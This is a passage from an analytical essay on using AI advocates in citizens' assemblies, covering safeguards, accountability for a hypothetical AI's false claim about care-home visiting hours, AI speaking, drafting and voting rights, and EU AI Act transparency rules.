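Suppose average support for new flats is 50 out of 100, the AI treats 70 as neutral, and p is 0.1. Rewriting everyone's view once raises average support by 2 points. If λ is 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, so support eventually rises by nearly 4 points. The effect would probably be smaller at a table where people also hear each other directly, so it is a more serious concern for systems like the Habermas Machine, whose users never talk to each other.

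### How well the safeguards work

A panel of tenants could approve the tenants' brief before the assembly starts. This is the best protection against an advocate that is too weak, because tenants know what the brief leaves out. They should also check the AI's answers to likely questions, since someone reading quickly could easily have approved the sentence behind Grok's slant.

Somebody still has to choose the panel. The council might favour tenants who get on well with their landlords. If a tenants' association chooses, people with old, cheap leases might dominate it and have little interest in new homes. Choosing the panel by lottery would make both problems less likely. Future residents are harder to consult, though the organiser could ask commuters and families on the housing waiting list. Housebuilders may be the keenest to pay for an advocate for future residents, but they want high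 prices as well as more homes.

A balanced oversight group could supervise all the decisions about the advocates. Scotland tried something similar, without AI, for its Climate Assembly in 2020. A stewarding group of about 25 people included politicians, business people and two representatives of the protest movement Extinction Rebellion (XR). In XR's account, published by Bella Caledonia as *If citizens assemblies are the way forward* (2020), civil servants wanted to ask how Scotland should respond to climate change, and XR proposed a workshop to decide the question. The final question was how Scotland should change to tackle "the climate emergency" effectively and fairly.

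Extinction Rebellion (XR) left the group organising Scotland's Climate Assembly days before the assembly first met. The BBC's *Extinction Rebellion hits out at Scotland's climate change citizen assembly* reports XR's complaint that civil servants increasingly controlled the process, and the government's reply that it had no influence over the content of the meetings. The Scottish Government's official research report, *Scotland's Climate Assembly*, found that some organisers were unsure who made the final decisions, but it doesn't settle the dispute. One organiser credited XR with the best parts of the assembly, and another worried that the assembly's value-laden question would produce predictable answers.

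The Scottish group influenced the agenda, but a seat on such a group also gives partisans a chance to capture it. The housing assembly's group would need a written list of the decisions it controls, and it should approve any later change to a brief. Boeker and Elstub would also put ordinary citizens on the planning committee and let assembly members challenge the terms of reference.

Publishing the instructions lets outsiders look for bias, as they did with Grok. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* calls for open prompts and further auditing of AI systems like the one it describes. The organiser should publish the facilitator's instructions and the advocates' briefs several weeks before the assembly, and give critics access to the version of the model that the assembly will use. Publication won't reveal a slant that comes from the model's training, but tests might.

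Using separate suppliers for separate roles would stop one company from influencing the whole discussion, but it would do less to prevent shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. After adjusting for accuracy, this rate was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, and more accurate models shared more of their errors.

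*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies. Their errors on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models. Random guessing may set too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Even so, the organiser should ask a planning officer about the height limit instead of relying on a second AI.

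Using different suppliers can also give one side a better model. The organiser could deal with this by swapping the two advocates' models at half the tables. If members tend to side with whichever advocate has a particular model, the organiser should tell them before the final vote. With only six tables, though, the swap would reveal only a large difference.

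## Accountability for what an AI advocate says

An AI advocate can mislead an assembly even when nobody has captured it. The people it speaks for may then want someone to answer for the mistake. They can get this only if they can identify who is responsible and that person explains what went wrong. Someone must also have the power to correct the mistake, and someone must be able to penalise anyone who behaved badly.

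### A false claim about visiting hours

Suppose a region in an EU country asks an assembly of 50 people how its care homes should cope with a staff shortage. One proposal would end visits at 5 pm instead of 8 pm and move the staff who look after evening visitors to the night shift. Few residents can travel to the assembly, so the organiser provides an AI advocate for them.

On the third day, a member asks what residents think of the proposal. The AI answers that they would accept shorter visiting hours in return for better care at night. In fact they would not, because many have children who work until six, and the evening visit is the best part of their day.

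The claim came from a survey in the AI's brief. In it, 64 per cent of residents agreed that evenings in their home should be quieter. They meant the television in the lounge, and no question mentioned visitors. The AI combined this answer with the proposal and inferred consent that nobody had given.

| | What they knew | What they could have done before | What they can do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | They wanted their evening visits | Correct the brief, if anyone had shown it to them | Object, if anyone tells them about the claim |
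| Organiser | Residents would not hear the session | Ask residents about each proposal | Tell the members and repeat the vote |
| Brief-writer | The survey did not ask about visits | Say so in the brief | Explain the survey and rewrite the brief |
| Operator (the firm running the software) | Exactly what the AI said | Block claims that have no source | Produce the record and suspend the AI |
| Model supplier | Its models sometimes draw unsupported conclusions | Warn customers about this | Improve a later model |

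The residents knew that the claim was false and the operator knew that the AI had made it, but neither knew both facts, so everyone involved can plausibly blame someone else.

The organiser deserves most of the blame, because it could see the whole arrangement and change any part of it. It let the AI answer a question that nobody had asked the residents. The brief-writer comes next, for leaving out a limit of the survey that would have taken one sentence to state. The supplier had little to do with this claim, unless it had advertised its model as a reliable way to find out what people want.

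### Someone to ask, and something to tell them

The members know the AI as "the residents' advocate", which suggests that the claim comes from the residents. A resident's daughter who wants to complain would have to work out which of four organisations to phone. The organiser can prevent this by naming one person, before the assembly starts, to answer for everything the AI says. That person needs access to the brief and the transcripts, and the power to stop the AI, or they will take the blame for statements they could not check or prevent.

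If the members asked the AI why it made the claim, it would generate a new, fluent answer that may not describe how it arrived at the claim. A better method is to ask the original question many times with and without the survey finding in the brief, much as the researchers did with Grok's guidelines. The operator can do this only if it has kept the brief and transcript and can still use the same version of the model.

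Whoever explains the mistake also needs a standard to judge it by. This is partly why Enríquez and colleagues leave accountability out of their four principles for democratic AI. In their view, accountability helps to enforce commitments but doesn't determine what they should be. Similarly, they argue that a system could be completely transparent about how it works and still manipulate people.

The care-home organiser could have set a simple standard under which the AI may report what residents have said, must label anything it infers, and may not agree to anything on their behalf. The visiting-hours claim would then clearly have broken it. Without one, the operator could argue that an advocate is supposed to interpret its evidence.

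The residents, as well as the members, are owed an explanation. A short letter would be enough: "You told us the evenings were noisy, and we wrongly took this to mean you wanted fewer visitors."

### Correcting the claim before it counts

Residents can't correct what an AI advocate says about their wishes unless they hear about it. The operator could therefore send every such statement to a panel of residents the same evening and ask for a reply by morning. An open invitation to check the transcripts would probably achieve less, since few of Habermolt's users ever revised what their agents had written.

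Some residents would need help to reply, and their helpers may have their own interests. A care worker might prefer the new shifts, while a son who visits at seven would not. The panel should record who helped each resident, and the organiser should not count a relative's opinion as the resident's.

The correction then has to reach everyone who heard the claim, ideally before they vote. If it arrives after a close vote, the members should vote again, even if few say the claim changed their minds, because people can't always tell what influenced them.

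If the assembly has already sent its report to the regional council, the organiser should send the council the correction too and ask it to respond to both. Rewriting the AI's brief would prevent the same mistake next time, but it would not correct the false claim in the report the council already has.

### Penalties without an employer

Switching the AI off protects the members from further mistakes but is hardly a penalty, since the AI has no job or reputation to lose. The people behind it do have these to lose, and the council could refuse to hire the organiser again, or the organiser could drop the operator. Losing one assembly as a customer would barely matter to a large model supplier.

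The residents can do none of this, because they have no contract with any of these organisations. The council does, but it may welcome a recommendation that eases its staff shortage. Its contract could therefore give the residents' panel the right to suspend the advocate, and let an independent person decide whether to withhold part of the organiser's fee.

It would be wise to penalise the organiser heavily for mistakes it hides and not at all for those it reports and corrects within a day. Penalising every mistake would give the organiser a reason not to look for them.

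### The same mistake from a human spokesperson

Suppose the chair of a residents' association had read the same survey and told the assembly the same thing. The members would know who had said it. They could ask him why, and he might admit that he had never checked. A resident could phone him that evening, and he could withdraw the claim the next morning in front of everyone who had heard it. If he refused, the association could replace him.

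This comparison overstates how accountable human spokespeople are, because it assumes that the residents chose their spokesman. If the company that owns the homes had sent its customer-relations manager instead, the residents could identify her and complain about her, but not remove her. The witnesses in the Scottish juries, all of them human, complained that nobody faced any consequences for giving bad evidence.

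A human's remarks at a small table may leave no record, but an AI's operator can search the transcripts of every table for a mistaken claim about visiting hours and correct it wherever it appears. The operator may have to, because the AI can make the same mistake at every table on the same morning.

The chair's visits to the homes give him an advantage that is harder to replace. He might have remembered the children arriving at half past six and hesitated before answering, whereas the AI had only the survey. But the organiser could have instructed the AI to say "Nobody has asked them that" whenever its brief contained no answer, and a member could then have phoned to ask.

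### Whether an AI should have a seat

So far the AI has only answered questions, but some writers would consider giving it a larger role. *Chatbot Democracy* (Croce, 2025) explores how chatbots could widen access to government and facilitate deliberation, "and perhaps even act as posthuman representatives" within it. The essay raises this as a possibility and calls for evaluating both the effects of such systems and their design during development.

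AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* argues more confidently for AI that represents individual citizens. It starts by observing that representative democracy exists because people can't all be in the room for every decision. This is literally true of the care-home residents, who already depend on others to speak for them. An AI could at least consult each of them, which no politician has time to do.

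Enríquez and colleagues take the opposite view, wanting AI to help citizens express their own opinions and understand each other's, "rather than speaking on their behalf". One reason is that communities need to be able to verify that a statement made in their name represents their members. The residents had no chance to verify what was said in their name.

They also object to liquid democracy, in which people can vote themselves or pass their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on again. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which groups that delegated did worse than both groups where everyone voted and groups where people could abstain. Participants found it hard to judge who would make a good delegate. This is only indirect evidence about AI, but a resident would probably find an AI at least as hard to judge as a neighbour.

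Enríquez and colleagues draw on the philosophers Lazar and Manuali, who would keep language models away from formal democratic decisions but see a use for them in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, organise, and hold their leaders to account. One good reason for this distinction is that a fair vote has value apart from its result. Someone who loses a vote among equals has some reason to accept the outcome, and an AI's correct prediction of the same outcome would not give them that reason.

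It is unclear whether a citizens' assembly counts as formal or informal. It only gives advice, which suggests it is informal, but a public authority commissions it, its members vote under fixed rules, and the authority promises to respond. Whether an AI belongs in an assembly depends on what the AI would be allowed to do.

### Speakers who don't have to live with the result

One argument for excluding the AI altogether is that it has no standing to speak about visiting hours, because it will never grow old in a care home or wait for a visitor.

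Requiring advocates to live under the rules being debated would also exclude people whom assemblies rightly invite. A specialist in geriatric medicine from another country won't live under the region's rules, and neither will a lawyer who speaks for a resident. Most of the 50 members don't live in a care home, and some never will.

Unlike the AI, these people have something to lose if they speak carelessly or disloyally. The specialist has a professional reputation. The lawyer has duties to the client, who can complain or find another lawyer. A daughter with legal authority to make decisions for her mother may not have to live with the results, but she has to act in her mother's interests, and a court may be able to remove her if she doesn't. So the better objection is that there may be nobody accountable for what the AI says, and an organiser can meet it by making someone accountable.

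The argument about standing is more convincing for voting. Members can listen to a specialist and reject the advice, but a vote helps decide the matter even if it persuades no one. Assemblies already let experts speak but not vote. The members vote because a lottery picked them from the population that will pay for the care homes and may one day need them.

### Speaking, drafting and voting

A seat usually includes the rights to speak, help with drafting and vote. An organiser can grant an AI one of these rights without the others.

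Speaking for residents is the easiest role to justify, as long as the AI keeps to what they have said and a named person answers for it. Enríquez and colleagues' position would rule out even this, and their alternative is better for many residents. For example, an AI could help a woman who has lost her speech after a stroke to write her own statement, so that the assembly hears her words instead of a summary of what residents want. This works less well for someone with advanced dementia, because somebody else will have to speak for them in any case.

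Drafting gives an advocate more influence than it may seem to. Suppose the AI suggests the sentence "Residents accept that visits will end earlier", and the members leave it in because the rest of the paragraph is good. Months later, the council reads it as the assembly's own finding. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish between an AI that discovers agreement in what people have said and one that generates the agreement itself, which risks replacing their deliberation. An advocate could safely propose amendments if each one carried the advocate's name and a source for every claim about residents, and if a member had to adopt it before the others could vote on it.

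**Voting** would change the balance of power even if every AI voted honestly. The assembly needs 40 of its 50 votes to pass a recommendation. If the organiser adds three AI advocates with a vote each, there are 53 votes, and the 80 per cent threshold becomes

0.8 × 53 = 42.4, or 43 votes.

If all three AIs vote against the recommendation, it needs the votes of 43 of the 50 human members (86 per cent). If there were six AIs and all voted against, it would need 45 (90 per cent). Whoever decided how many constituencies got an advocate would therefore also decide how hard it was to pass a recommendation.

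A delegated agent that votes for one absent person raises a different problem. If Dilys, the care worker from the bus assembly, tells her agent how to vote before it attends, she has in effect sent a postal vote without hearing the evidence. If the agent decides after hearing the evidence, the vote depends on its judgement, and she may not find out how it voted until after the count. Neither arrangement lets her hear the evidence and the other members before deciding, which is the purpose of an assembly.

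### What the EU's transparency rules cover

The EU's AI Act provides part of what the residents would need. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or put it into service under their own name, from deployers, who use one under their own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

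In the care-home case, the operator is probably the provider if it sells the advocate under its own name. The organiser is probably the deployer, because it decides what to use the AI for and how, even if it has no technical control. An organiser that modified a commercial system and put its own name on it could become a provider too. The guidelines give retraining as an example of a modification, but it is less clear whether a long brief would count.

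The council may be neither. In one of the Commission's examples, a company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. Keeping the organiser independent protects an assembly from the commissioner's influence, but it may also free the commissioner from these duties.

Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission, AI agents must also disclose the person on whose behalf they act. The Commission's examples are tasks such as making bookings and negotiating contracts, where the agent has an obvious client. Dilys's agent clearly acts for Dilys, but the care-home advocate could be acting for the residents, who never instructed it, or for the organiser, which did. An honest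 introduction for the care-home advocate would name the organiser and say how many residents had contributed to the brief.

These duties cover only direct interaction, so they may not apply if a human facilitator reads the AI's statement aloud, even though the members hear the same words.

Under a separate rule, deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, which include public services. A report on the assembly's website probably counts as published, but a note that only the 50 members can see probably doesn't, because the guidelines exclude text restricted to a small, closed group.

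The deployer can leave out the label if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance of the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review has to include fact-checking, not just a spelling check. Such a review might catch the false visiting-hours claim, but an organiser could skip the review, add the label and publish the claim without breaking this rule.

Anyone affected by a suspected breach can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A resident could complain that the advocate had not disclosed that it was an AI. She could not use the transparency rules to complain that it had misrepresented her, because they don't require an advocate to be accurate. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply and could matter if the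 brief contained details of residents' health.

The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. An AI advocate that a university tested on volunteers might qualify. One used in an assembly that sends recommendations to a council probably would not, even if researchers were studying the assembly, because it would also serve another purpose.

### Rules on influencing votes

The Act has stricter rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Recital 62 of the Act, which gives the reasons for this rule, refers to undue outside interference with the right to vote.

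An assembly's vote on visiting hours is neither an election nor a referendum, so the care-home advocate is probably not high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 support this reading. Their test, quoted in European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, is whether a system is "specifically intended to have an effect on the electorate's choice or turnout", so the mere possibility of such an effect is not enough.

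An assembly that meets before a referendum, like the Irish one on abortion, is a harder case. If the organiser streamed the AI advocate's speeches or let the public question it online, voters would hear an AI arguing for one side of a question they will soon decide. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, which gives examples for this part of the Act, counts as high-risk a "virtual spokesperson" that political actors use to persuade voters to support a candidate or policy. It does not count a neutral chatbot that tells people where and when to vote as high-risk.

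The advocate resembles the first example in what it says, but the organiser could argue that the advocate's purpose is to inform the assembly's members. The draft treats political parties and other organisations that deploy the system alike, so being a charity or a public body would not exempt the organiser. The examples don't mention citizens' assemblies, but the Commission could still add them before it adopts the final guidelines, which it planned to do by the end of 2026.

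Even a high-risk AI advocate would not have to meet the stricter requirements yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. The amendment did not delay the transparency duties for AI systems that talk to people.

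In December 2026, a care-home resident in the EU can expect the advocate to identify itself as an AI. If she wants the claim about visiting hours withdrawn before the council acts on it, she will probably have to rely on promises in the organiser's contract or published rules.
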